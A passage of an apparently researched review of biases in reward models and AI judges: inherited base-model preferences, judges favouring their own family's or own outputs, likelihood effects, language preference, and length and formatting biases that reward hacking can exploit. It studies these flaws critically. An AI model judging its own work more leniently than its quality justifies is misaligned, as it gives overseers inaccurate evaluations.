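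The ten public reward models differ in more than their starting models, including in size. Three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical data and settings. They used either about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback. Every 1,000 training steps, they saved the model and repeated the token search.

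In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and stabilised about a third of the way through training, but never closed. Each model moved toward the other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words like "choice" and lowered them for communion words like "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "accuracy".

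The amount of data mattered more than its source. Reducing the difference between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 comparisons. That number may depend on the training method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training all the weights might erase more of the starting model's preferences with the same data.

Two further results suggest that 100,000 comparisons is not a general threshold. In an exploratory run, a reward model built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B leaned toward communion even more strongly than Gemma's. Its gap didn't narrow during training on Skywork, and may have widened. The gap with Llama also remained at the largest data size. The gap should have shrunk if training simply removed inherited preferences over time, so the starting model may also affect what a reward model learns from the comparisons.

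The other result comes from reward models that a different team, Yang and colleagues, trained in 2024 on more than 630,000 comparisons. Gemma-based and Llama-based versions still differed markedly. These models keep the original next-token output, and their training includes a penalty to preserve their ability to generate text. The penalty may well also preserve the starting model's preferences, but nobody has trained matching versions without it. The "Love" and "Freedom" reward models from the first section belong to this group, so the contrast between them may overstate what ordinary reward models inherit.

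Together, the controlled runs are good evidence that the choice of starting model affects learned preferences. But they tracked only one pair of values, in models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how fast other inherited preferences fade.

### Whole responses from the same family

Scoring one-word answers is only a small part of what a reward model does. The questions have no correct answer, and a leaning toward "freedom" may hardly affect the score of a 300-word explanation of photosynthesis. The 2025 paper also searched for high-scoring sequences of several tokens. The 2026 paper cites this as preliminary evidence that the findings extend to longer text, but the search covered only one reward model, based on Gemma, so it couldn't show whether longer answers reveal the same difference between model families.

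Better evidence on whole responses comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the benchmark above. In an appendix, Malik and colleagues had many reward models rank eight language models' responses to each of 977 prompts. The reward models had started from Qwen, Llama or Tulu, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Malik and colleagues then compared the average rank that each group gave to each language model's responses.

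The responses surely differed in quality, but that doesn't spoil the comparison. If Qwen wrote better answers than Llama, all the reward models should tend to rank Qwen higher. What matters is whether Qwen-based reward models rank Qwen's answers higher than Llama-based and Tulu-based ones rank the same answers. They did, and each of the other groups also favoured its own family. Malik and colleagues describe the preference as slight but statistically significant. (Studies of AI judges had already found a similar preference.)

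Training data also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on the Skywork data did, probably because the Tulu data contains responses from a Tulu model. But the own-family preference remained among reward models trained on the same data.

A likelihood effect could explain this result, because a language model usually gives its own family's text a higher probability than other models do. Inherited associations could also explain it. A Llama-based reward model might treat formats or arguments that Llama often uses as signs of a good answer, without any general preference for probable text. Malik and colleagues did not compute likelihoods, so their result supports inheritance but can't distinguish between these two explanations.

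The result shows that the base model isn't the only source of a reward model's preferences. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were built from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. If reward models that start from them favour different responses, the difference must come from later training. For these reward models, likelihood under the instruction-tuned starting model may therefore explain preferences better than likelihood under the shared base model.

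Reward models also inherit useful abilities from the language models they start from, so a difference between reward models from different families is not always a bias. With the same preference data, a reward model that started from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6% on the benchmark's maths questions, while one that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 61.7%. Even one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 69.9%, below the Qwen model.

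It is also hard to avoid inherited preferences by using a reward model from another family. Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Tulu model that initially averaged 54.1 across nine tests. Good Tulu-based reward models trained on similar prompts raised the average to about 60. Llama-based reward models did better on the reward-model benchmark but raised the average to only 54.5 to 56.4. The experiment doesn't show whether inherited preferences caused this difference.

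### Do common words score higher?

The most direct test of whether reward models favour probability as such is a short analysis in the 2025 paper. Christian and colleagues checked whether more frequent English words scored higher as answers to questions about the best, greatest and worst thing ever. Positive words tend to be more frequent than negative ones and should score higher on the first two questions, so the researchers repeated the analysis controlling for how positive each word is. The table shows how many of the ten reward models scored frequent words significantly higher.

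| Question | Frequency alone | Controlling for positivity |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The paper calls this a mere-exposure effect in reward models and suggests that it may reflect leakage from the base models. The control weakens that interpretation considerably for the two positive questions, where significant results fall from 18 to 7 out of 20, but the effect survives for the question about the worst thing. Some of the drop could be due to lost statistical power, since the dictionaries of positive and negative words cover only part of the vocabulary.

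Word frequency is also a crude proxy for likelihood. "The" is the most common word in English, but it is a poor answer to any of these questions. A regression on the starting models' probabilities for each answer given the prompt would be a much better test.

Some high-scoring answers were clearly improbable. The Gemma-based reward model from the "Love" example gave its second-highest score to "felicity". It also ranked "sonder", a word invented in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own, above "wonder" and "joy". The search for longer answers found ungrammatical text, including its top-scoring answer for the best thing ever, which ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" These examples show that probability is far from dominating the score, but they don't rule out a positive $\alpha$, since a small bonus for probable text could coexist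 with a large one for enthusiasm.

### Why did less predictable languages score higher?

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* seems to suggest the opposite. Four reward models scored English prompts and responses from RewardBench, along with professional human translations into 22 other languages. Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between a language's share of web pages and its average reward. In one example, a response that accepted the premise that free speech leads to hate speech scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

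As noted in the first section, languages with a higher total negative log-likelihood often got higher rewards. This might suggest a negative $\alpha$, but the totals also depend on how many tokens each language needs.

Under Llama 3.1 8B, the average total was 9,441 for Hebrew and 3,603 for English, but the per-token averages were almost the same, at 33.97 and 33.52. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from Hebrew needing about 2.6 times as many tokens for the same content. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* defends using totals by arguing that averaging hides how hard a language is, since text in an unfamiliar language is both harder for the model to predict and split into more tokens. This is a reasonable argument for totals as a measure of difficulty, but when the per-token average barely varies, the total is nearly proportional to the token count. The correlation could then just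 as well come from reward models favouring responses with more tokens.

The figures are also suspicious. Random guessing among Llama's 128,000 tokens would average 11.8 per token, so an average above 33 means Llama did far worse than chance. A working language model should do much better than that on ordinary text in any of these languages. Either the published figures are on a different scale or they were computed incorrectly. Qwen's totals are even higher, while Gemma's are much lower.

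If reward models favoured text because it was improbable, less likely responses should also score higher within a single language. The next table compares the two patterns for the benchmark's harder chat questions. Positive numbers mean responses with a higher total negative log-likelihood scored higher.

| Reward model | Rank correlation across languages | Average slope within a language | Languages with a significant slope (of 23) |
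|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM (Qwen) | +0.86 | +0.81 | 23 positive |
| Skywork (Gemma) | +0.63 | −0.88 | 3 negative |
| Skywork (Llama) | +0.55 | −1.73 | 16 negative |
| URM (Llama) | +0.50 | −1.33 | 23 negative |

For three of the four reward models, the sign reverses. Even the slopes within a language don't estimate $\alpha$, because longer responses have higher total negative log-likelihood and the comparison doesn't control for quality. The slopes also depend on the task. URM's slope was significantly negative in all 23 languages for these chat questions and significantly positive in all 23 for safety questions. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* concludes that uncertainty can't fully explain the differences between languages. For the Llama-based Skywork model on the harder chat questions, total negative log-likelihood explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while language explained 16.5%.

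The study also tried measures of uncertainty that don't use token probabilities. URM predicts five attributes of a response, such as helpfulness, and languages in which these predictions differed more from one another had higher average scores, with a correlation of 0.73. Across individual responses the correlation was 0.92, so high that the differences may partly restate the score. Even if they do measure uncertainty, uncertainty about a response's quality doesn't imply that its text is improbable.

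Translation could explain why English came last. English is the only language in which the reward models scored the original responses, and translators may have smoothed awkward wording or softened offensive content. But translation alone can't explain the differences among the other 22 languages unless its quality varied a lot between them. Greek had the highest average, at 0.54 on a standardised scale, while Chinese and Indonesian averaged −0.38 and English −0.54.

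A simpler explanation may be that reward models miss more faults in languages they handle less well. The study's average scores cover only the rejected response from each pair, which is usually the flawed one, and a reward model that misses the flaw gives a higher score. The Llama-based Skywork model scored the better chat response at least as high as the worse one in 99% of English pairs but only 74% of Hebrew pairs. Scores also varied most in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, as they would if reward models distinguished good responses from bad ones less sharply in those three languages.

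If this explanation is right, good responses should score lower in less familiar languages, because the reward model would miss some of their strengths too. A preference for improbable text gives no reason to expect this. The researchers must already have scored the good responses to calculate those accuracy figures, so they could check this without a new experiment.

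## Do AI judges prefer text they find easy to predict?

AI judges tend to favour text they find easy to predict, and this may explain part of their preference for responses from their own model family. In one analysis, accounting for each judge's own likelihoods reduced the family preference by 61%. The effect may not come from training after the base-model stage, since it changed little in a study that followed two models through that training. It is still unclear how much of the effect is bias, because researchers have struggled to make text less predictable without making it worse.

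### The first measurements

In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) introduced the term likelihood bias for a judge's tendency to overrate likely text and underrate unlikely text, compared with human raters. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B score short texts that people had already rated, then subtracted the human score from the judge's. They measured bias as the rank correlation between this difference and the text's log-likelihood. The correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama on sentences describing a set of database facts, and 0.43 and 0.21 on corrections of ungrammatical sentences. GPT-3.5's likelihoods weren't available, so its correlations also use Llama's.

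Those correlations may partly come from length, because Ohi and colleagues used total log-likelihood, which is usually higher for shorter texts. A longer sentence can cover more of the facts, so people may give it a higher score for coverage. Even a judge that scored at random would then underrate long sentences relative to people's scores, and so appear to favour likely ones. On the database task, both judges had their highest bias scores on relevance and coverage, the two criteria where they agreed least with people. Ohi and colleagues offer a different explanation, that likelihood is a reasonable guide to fluency but a poor guide to whether a sentence matches the facts.

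*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first appeared in 2024) connected likelihood to self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs more than their quality justifies. The study used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' responses. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other chatbot's.

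That 52-point gap probably overstates the bias. People had preferred GPT-4's response in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs. If GPT-4's responses usually were better, some of its 278 losses were probably close calls or careless votes, and a judge that tracked quality perfectly would disagree with people on those pairs too.

Wataoka and colleagues tested the link with likelihood by grouping pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two responses, then comparing how often judges and people picked each response. They did this for six open models, but couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Four of the six judges responded more strongly to perplexity than people did, as did several Llama models in a follow-up. For those four judges, the pattern was similar whether or not the pair included the judge's own response. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference may simply be a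 preference for low-perplexity text, since a model's own text usually has low perplexity.

The human votes partly control for quality, but an AI judge that favors low-perplexity text more strongly than the voters do isn't necessarily biased. Single votes are noisy, so if lower-perplexity responses tend to be better, a more consistent evaluator would also choose them more often than the average voter does.

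### Comparing judges instead of responses

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may also prefer its own text because that text is better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Who Judges Matters* by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same responses, as Malik and colleagues did for reward models. No judge in the *Who Judges Matters* experiment saw its own outputs, so the study measures preference for the judge's model family rather than for its own text.

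The experiment used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared responses from all six pairs of families, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. If a judge picked a different winner when the order changed, Awuni and colleagues counted the pair of responses as a tie. The two responses in each pair therefore share one unit of support.

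Write $P(j,c)$ for the average support that judge $j$ gives to responses from family $c$. It has three parts:

$$P(j,c)=0.5+b_c+\gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is how well family $c$ does on average across all the judges, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is any extra support it gets from judge $j$. Both sum to zero across the four families, and $\gamma$ also sums to zero across the four judges.

The obvious way to measure bias is to ask how much more a judge supports its own family, $f$, than the other three. That difference works out as

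$$P(f,f)-\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{c\neq f}P(f,c)=\tfrac{4}{3}\,(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$$

The $b_f$ term is the problem. A judge from a family that writes good responses looks biased because it correctly prefers them, while a judge from a weak family can look fair despite a real bias. The solution is to compare how much support the same family's responses get from their own judge and from the other three judges:

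$$P(f,f)-\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f)=\tfrac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}$$

The family's average strength cancels out, and Awuni and colleagues call the result the same-family lift. The table shows how much the choice of comparison matters.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Comparing responses | Comparing judges (lift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
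| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks fair when we compare responses, but both show the same lift when we compare judges. The response comparison has a correlation of 0.95 with how often each family's responses win, so it mostly reflects quality. Both measures average 6.7 percentage points across families because the families' strengths sum to zero, so switching to the judge comparison changes which judges look biased but not the overall size of the effect.

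Even the lift can overstate a judge's preference for its own family. Suppose the Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges each give their own family 6 extra points and take 2 from each other family. All three then score Llama's responses 2 points too low, so Llama would show a lift of 2 points even if its own judge were fair. Its measured lift was 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 6.0, so the evidence that the Llama judge favours its family is weak.

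When smaller judges repeated part of the experiment without the numerical compression used in the main run, the average lift was nearly the same, at 6.6 points. The lift stayed positive in all 72 variants of the analysis but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so its direction is much more certain than its size. Removing the Qwen judge lowered the average lift to 3.7 points.

Some of that uncertainty comes from position bias. Judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. Ordinary inconsistency can't explain a rate above 50%, because a judge that picks a given response with probability $p$ in either order reverses itself with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. A judge that picked the first response 88% of the time, regardless of content, would match Gemma's rate.

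Counting reversals as ties removes this bias but also hides any family preference in those pairs. In the pairs where the verdict didn't change, the lift was 21.1 points. That figure isn't a better estimate, because those pairs are a selected group and many more of them come from Qwen than from Gemma.

### How much of the family preference goes with likelihood?

The responses in a comparison can differ in quality even when a family's average strength is held fixed. Awuni and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression to the support each response received. Coming from the judge's own family had a coefficient of 0.270, which multiplies a response's odds of support by 1.31. Controlling for the families' strength, the responses' length and their similarity in style didn't reduce the coefficient, which ended at 0.301.

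Those controls for strength come from the same judges' verdicts, so the researchers also controlled for human ratings. Two annotators compared 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266. For the 248 of these that could be matched to the judges' verdicts, the family coefficient was 0.370 before controlling for the human rating and 0.382 after. Differences in quality don't seem to explain the preference, although annotators who disagreed on about a third of the pairs could have missed small differences.

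The judges' likelihoods made much more difference. Awuni and colleagues computed the per-token log-likelihood that each judge gave to the first 400 characters of each response. It averaged −0.69 for responses from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4. They then added the difference in likelihood between the two responses to the regression with the other controls:

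| | Own-family coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Without likelihood | 0.299 | 1.35 |
| With likelihood | 0.116 | 1.12 |

A response with a likelihood lead of one standard deviation had about 1.15 times the odds of support (coefficient 0.144). The coefficient was almost the same for responses from the judge's own family and from other families, which fits the earlier finding that judges respond to perplexity whoever wrote the text. In the HelpSteer regression on human ratings, the odds ratio for the same lead was at least 1.42. This difference doesn't show that judges are less biased than people, because the human regression had fewer controls and the many ties here pull the judges' coefficient towards zero.

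Awuni and colleagues describe the 61% drop as a statistical association and don't claim that likelihood causes 61% of the preference. As with reward models, a model family's formatting habits could make its text both more predictable and more attractive to its own judge. A response may also be predictable because the judge would have reasoned the same way, and the judge may be right to prefer it. The percentage itself is also hard to interpret, because adding a predictor to a logistic regression can change the other coefficients even when the predictors are unrelated.

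The remaining coefficient of 0.116 isn't clear evidence of a separate family preference either. The likelihood of the first 400 characters is a rough measure of how predictable a long response is, and controlling for a rough measure usually removes only part of an effect. Using likelihoods for whole responses might shrink the coefficient further.

The preference is large enough to affect rankings. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that uses an AI judge, the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten was 1.09 points, much smaller than the 6.7-point lift. The two measures aren't equivalent, so the comparison is only rough. In the experiment, replacing a balanced panel of judges with one that included a judge from the same model family as one of the candidates changed 18.5% of outcomes.

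### Does training strengthen the effect?

The judges in that experiment had already had instruction and preference training. This training makes a model's writing more predictable, so it might also make the model favor predictable writing when it acts as a judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tests this by following two 7-billion-parameter models from their base versions through later stages of training. OLMo-2 has four public versions: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to imitate example answers, one after DPO, and a final one after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Zephyr, which started from Mistral 7B, has base, SFT and DPO versions.

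Each version wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, such as one for a very short story about the last phone call ever made. The researchers measured predictability as per-token log-likelihood, with the writing prompt placed before the story. Without the prompt, a story consisting only of the word "Silence" averaged −6.2 per token.

Training made the writing more predictable, and almost all of the change came with SFT. The base model of the other family scored each story. Stories by the trained OLMo-2 versions were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than those by the base version, and stories by the trained Zephyr versions were 24% to 25% less surprising than those by their base version.

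Compared with the base model, the fully trained model assigned higher likelihood to stories from later training stages. OLMo-2's final version gave a per-token log-likelihood 0.43 lower than the base model's on base-model stories, 0.12 higher on SFT stories, and 0.57 higher on DPO stories. Zephyr showed the same order. Models assign high likelihood to their own samples, which exaggerates the difference between the first and last versions. But neither scoring model wrote OLMo-2's SFT or DPO stories, and those still followed the pattern.

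For the judging test, every version compared 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers didn't ask for a written verdict. They read off the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as the next token and averaged the results over both orders. Written with per-token log-likelihood $\bar\ell$ and length $m$, their regression is

$$p_x=a+b\,(\bar\ell_x-\bar\ell_y)+c\,(\log m_x-\log m_y)$$

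where $p_x$ is the probability of picking story $x$ over story $y$. A positive $b$ means that the judge leans towards the more predictable of two equally long stories. If training had taught the judges to reward predictable writing, $b$ would grow from one version to the next.

The table gives $b$ in percentage points for two wordings of the question. The last column shows the results of a check on whether the judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order.

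| Judge | $b$, "better" | $b$, "more creative" | Picks the intact story as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | +5.7 | +9.6 | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | +4.8 | +5.8 | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | +6.4 | +5.1 | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | +6.9 | +5.4 | 48% |
| Zephyr base | −2.4 | −4.0 | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | −2.3 | −5.2 | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | −7.6 | −12.0 | 40% |

The results from the "better" wording are more trustworthy because every judge passed the scrambling check with it. OLMo-2's lean towards predictable stories barely changed with training, while Zephyr leaned towards less predictable ones. The estimates are imprecise because there were only ten prompts, and only OLMo-2's base model has a "better" estimate that clearly differs from zero.

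The researchers therefore also calculated how much the lean could have grown during training without being detected. Their 95% upper bound is 2.7 points of pick probability for an average pair of stories. For a pair with a predictability gap at the 90th percentile, the bound is 4.9 points for OLMo-2 and 4.3 for Zephyr. The OLMo-2 base model's lean is only about 2.6 points for an average pair, so the results can't rule out that training doubled it.

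The sign of $b$ is also uncertain. The two stories in each pair came from different stages of training, and later stages produce more predictable text, so it is hard to distinguish a judge that prefers predictable stories from one that prefers the stories of better-trained models. Controlling for stage in longer stories only changed OLMo-2's "better" estimates to +3.2 points for the base model and about −1 for the DPO and final versions.

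Training had a much clearer effect on how the judges responded to the word "creative". When one of the two stories was scrambled, most of the trained judges defaulted to answering "A", and Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled story 87% of the time, the opposite of a preference for predictable text. The researchers suspect that it took "creative" to mean "unusual". On real pairs of stories, the same judges still gave varied answers.

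### Making text less predictable without making it worse

A cleaner test would use pairs of stories that differ in predictability but not in quality, all written by one model at one stage of training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tried three ways of producing such pairs with the final Zephyr model.

When asked for a story to which it would give less than a 10% probability, the model wrote slightly more predictable stories than usual. The researchers suspect that it turned to melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may well be predictable to a base model.

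Raising the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more common, lowered the per-token log-likelihood by 0.77, but it also made the stories less coherent. When the two authors rated four pairs for coherence without knowing which story was which, all the ordinary stories scored 5 out of 5, while the high-temperature stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4. In one of the high-temperature stories, a map shows a river that, in the next line, has been gone for centuries.

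The third method was to pick ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. The gap was only 0.18, and the authors gave two of the four less predictable stories they rated scores of 1 and 2. Across this method and the previous one, they judged the more predictable story better in six of eight pairs.

The researchers stopped before showing the pairs to any judge. A judge that preferred the predictable stories would have agreed with the human readers, so its choices couldn't have shown a bias. Eight pairs are too few to estimate how often unpredictable stories are worse, but the failure shows why the usual shortcut of raising the temperature is a poor test of a likelihood effect.

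### Self-preference when the right answer is known

Tasks with checkable answers avoid some of these problems, because researchers can count a judge's mistakes. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge whether responses met specific criteria. The benchmarks included IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems where the criterion is whether a program passes a given test. For each judge, the researchers divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failed responses by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

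Most judges had ratios above 1. The highest was GPT-5's on the programming problems, where it wrongly passed 38% of its own failures but only 1.9% of those by unrelated models. Part of this gap may be because a strong model makes subtler mistakes. But GPT-5's ratio was still between 5 and 12 when it was compared with each of three models of similar ability on tests that both had failed. The gap may also have a cause unrelated to likelihood, since a model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it the same way when judging the program.

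To test whether familiarity caused self-preference, Pombal and colleagues sorted all the outputs judged by each of the nine judges with public weights into four groups by perplexity. If perplexity fully explained self-preference, the ratio within each group should be close to 1. In the lowest-perplexity group it was 0.94 for IFEval, 1.03 for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 1.48 for LiveCodeBench.

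The LiveCodeBench result suggests that perplexity isn't the whole explanation, at least for code. But the control is coarse, because a group containing a quarter of all outputs covers a range of perplexities, and a judge's own outputs may be at the low end of that range. The other three groups contain too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable estimates. One LiveCodeBench ratio in those groups was 17.6, with an interval from 0 to 44.

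The results differed more clearly depending on whether a judge recognised its own work. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges correctly identified as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. Likelihood could still play a role, since a model might recognise its own text partly because the text is easy to predict.

The link with perplexity looks stronger in mathematics. Tian, Lu and colleagues (*Rectify Evaluation Preference*, 2025) collected solutions by Qwen2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to the same problems, and kept sets in which all three models reached the same final answer. That answer was correct in half of the sets and wrong in the other half. Each model then judged all 1,890 solutions.

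Qwen accepted 72% of its own incorrect solutions but only 33% of Mistral's, even though the final answers were identical. The other two judges showed no clear preference for their own solutions. Llama accepted Qwen's incorrect solutions about as often as its own, and Mistral accepted nearly everything.

Tian and colleagues then divided the solutions into ten groups by their perplexity under each judge. They measured leniency as the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted minus the share of correct solutions it rejected. All three judges became significantly less lenient as perplexity rose. Because the measure treats correct and wrong solutions separately, the trend can't arise just because high-perplexity solutions are more often wrong. But the trend doesn't show that predictability causes the leniency, because two solutions with the same answer can also differ in clarity, and a wrong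 solution that reads smoothly may contain a subtler error.

### Why judges prefer answers in English

Language is another case where likelihood explains only part of a preference. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges multiple-choice questions with one right and one wrong answer. They presented one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages, then swapped the languages. A judge with no language preference would be equally accurate in both versions. With English questions, most judges were more accurate when the right answer was in English, so they leaned towards English answers regardless of content.

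English answers also tend to have lower perplexity, so this could have been a likelihood effect. For the judge M-Prometheus 14B, however, the correlation between its preference and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, or 9% to 16% of the variation. Adding the answer's language to the regression explained more of the variation. The gain was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much smaller for Chinese. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

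Noise in the perplexity measurements may make the separate effect of language look larger than it is. Most of the dataset's answers are phrased differently from how a judge would phrase them, which raises their perplexity regardless of content. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's style before measuring perplexity, but couldn't check all the rewrites by hand. If the measurements are less reliable for Yoruba than for Chinese, part of the effect of likelihood would appear in the regression as an effect of language.

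The judges' preference for English also contrasts with the results in the previous section, where reward models gave English responses the lowest average scores. The reward models scored mostly flawed responses one at a time, while these judges chose between two answers. The contrast is a reason not to assume that a bias in AI judges will also appear in reward models.

### Can both 2026 results be right?

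In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni and colleagues found that likelihood predicts judges' choices, while *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found little sign that training makes judges favour predictable text. These results are compatible because a likelihood effect could already exist in the base model. Of the judges, OLMo-2's base version leaned most clearly towards predictable stories when asked which was better. Awuni and colleagues studied only finished judges, so their coefficient would include any effect left over from the base model. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* measured the change from each base model, which excludes that effect.

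The studies also measured predictability differently. Awuni and colleagues used each judge's own likelihood for the text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* used likelihoods from base models, even when the judge was a trained version. But its results on writing show that training changes which stories a model predicts easily. A trained judge might favour text that is likely under its current weights, and base-model likelihoods could miss much of that effect. Rescoring the stories with each trained judge would test this, and the stories and verdicts are public.

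No judge in the training study read stories by models from its own family either, where the difference in likelihood should be largest. The study covers only two small models and ten prompts for very short fiction, and many people value surprise more in fiction than in a factual answer. Neither study tested a closed commercial model. In the other experiments, the judges with the most self-preference were GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena and GPT-5 on programming problems, but the researchers couldn't compute the likelihoods needed to find out why.

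## How much do length and style sway learned preferences?

Length and style still affect reward models' scores in 2026, but no longer in one consistent direction. Some leading reward models give a correct maths solution a lower score when it is padded, while in tests on open-ended questions, reward models still tend to favour longer and more heavily formatted answers. These biases also distort estimates of the likelihood effect, which can come out too high or too low.

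In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of how much length could matter. When they compared responses of similar length from before and after reinforcement learning, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on general questions with long answers, 27% on conversations and 53% on technical questions. The rest came from writing longer responses. They then trained a model with a rule that rewarded only closeness to a target length, in place of the reward model. On the general questions, AI judges preferred this model to the original in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a model trained with the real reward.

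### Some newer reward models penalise padding

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them recent. Skywork made three of the recent ones, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B, and the Allen Institute for AI made the other, built on Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth model dates from 2023 and uses DeBERTa, an older kind of language model that processes text but doesn't generate it.

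Their test for length bias used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words, with instructions to keep the answer. A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct solution equally often whether or not it was padded. The table shows how often, in per cent, each reward model preferred the correct solution.

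| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |

The 2023 model couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was much longer. All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was padded.

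Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they curated training data to remove the preference for verbose answers. This is plausible, but the study doesn't compare models trained with and without that curation. Some of the penalty for longer answers may be deserved, because a small model that nearly triples the length of a solution can introduce mistakes.

The newer models seem to penalise padding rather than length in general. When each of them scored 64 answers to the same maths question, the average correlation between score and length was between −0.02 and +0.03. On open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, it was between −0.06 and +0.13. Across all of RewardBench 2, it was between +0.27 and +0.47, but those correlations mix different prompts and responses of different quality.

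Other tests still find the older bias. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena in which people had voted for the shorter answer and that answer was no more heavily formatted than the other. Five reward models agreed with these votes 33% of the time on average, ranging from 20% to 51%. One of the five, a Skywork model built on Qwen3 1.7B, agreed with 23% of the votes, although it belongs to the same series as the three that penalised padding.

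The reward models weren't necessarily wrong about two-thirds of the pairs, because some of the selected votes were probably careless or close calls, as with GPT-4's losses on Chatbot Arena. A benchmark called RM-Bench avoids this problem because one answer in each pair is known to be wrong. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, each answer has three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown, the notation that chatbots use for bold text, headings and lists. In the hard part of the benchmark, the wrong answer is always longer or more formatted than the right one. On that part, the reward models that Liu and colleagues tested picked the right answer only 53% of the time on average, hardly better than guessing. Some of those errors may reflect limited knowledge rather than a bias towards style.

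These results are compatible if developers have reduced the preference for padding but not the preference for detail and formatting. A padded maths solution adds words but little content, while a long chat answer often contains more information. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes a strong length bias in process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution.

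### Removing length from the score

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct the biases without retraining. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, $h$, and its last layer usually computes the score as a weighted sum, $w\cdot h$, plus a constant. The researchers averaged $h$ over padded correct solutions, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, $p$, is the direction in which padding moves $h$. They then removed that component from every response before scoring it:

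$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

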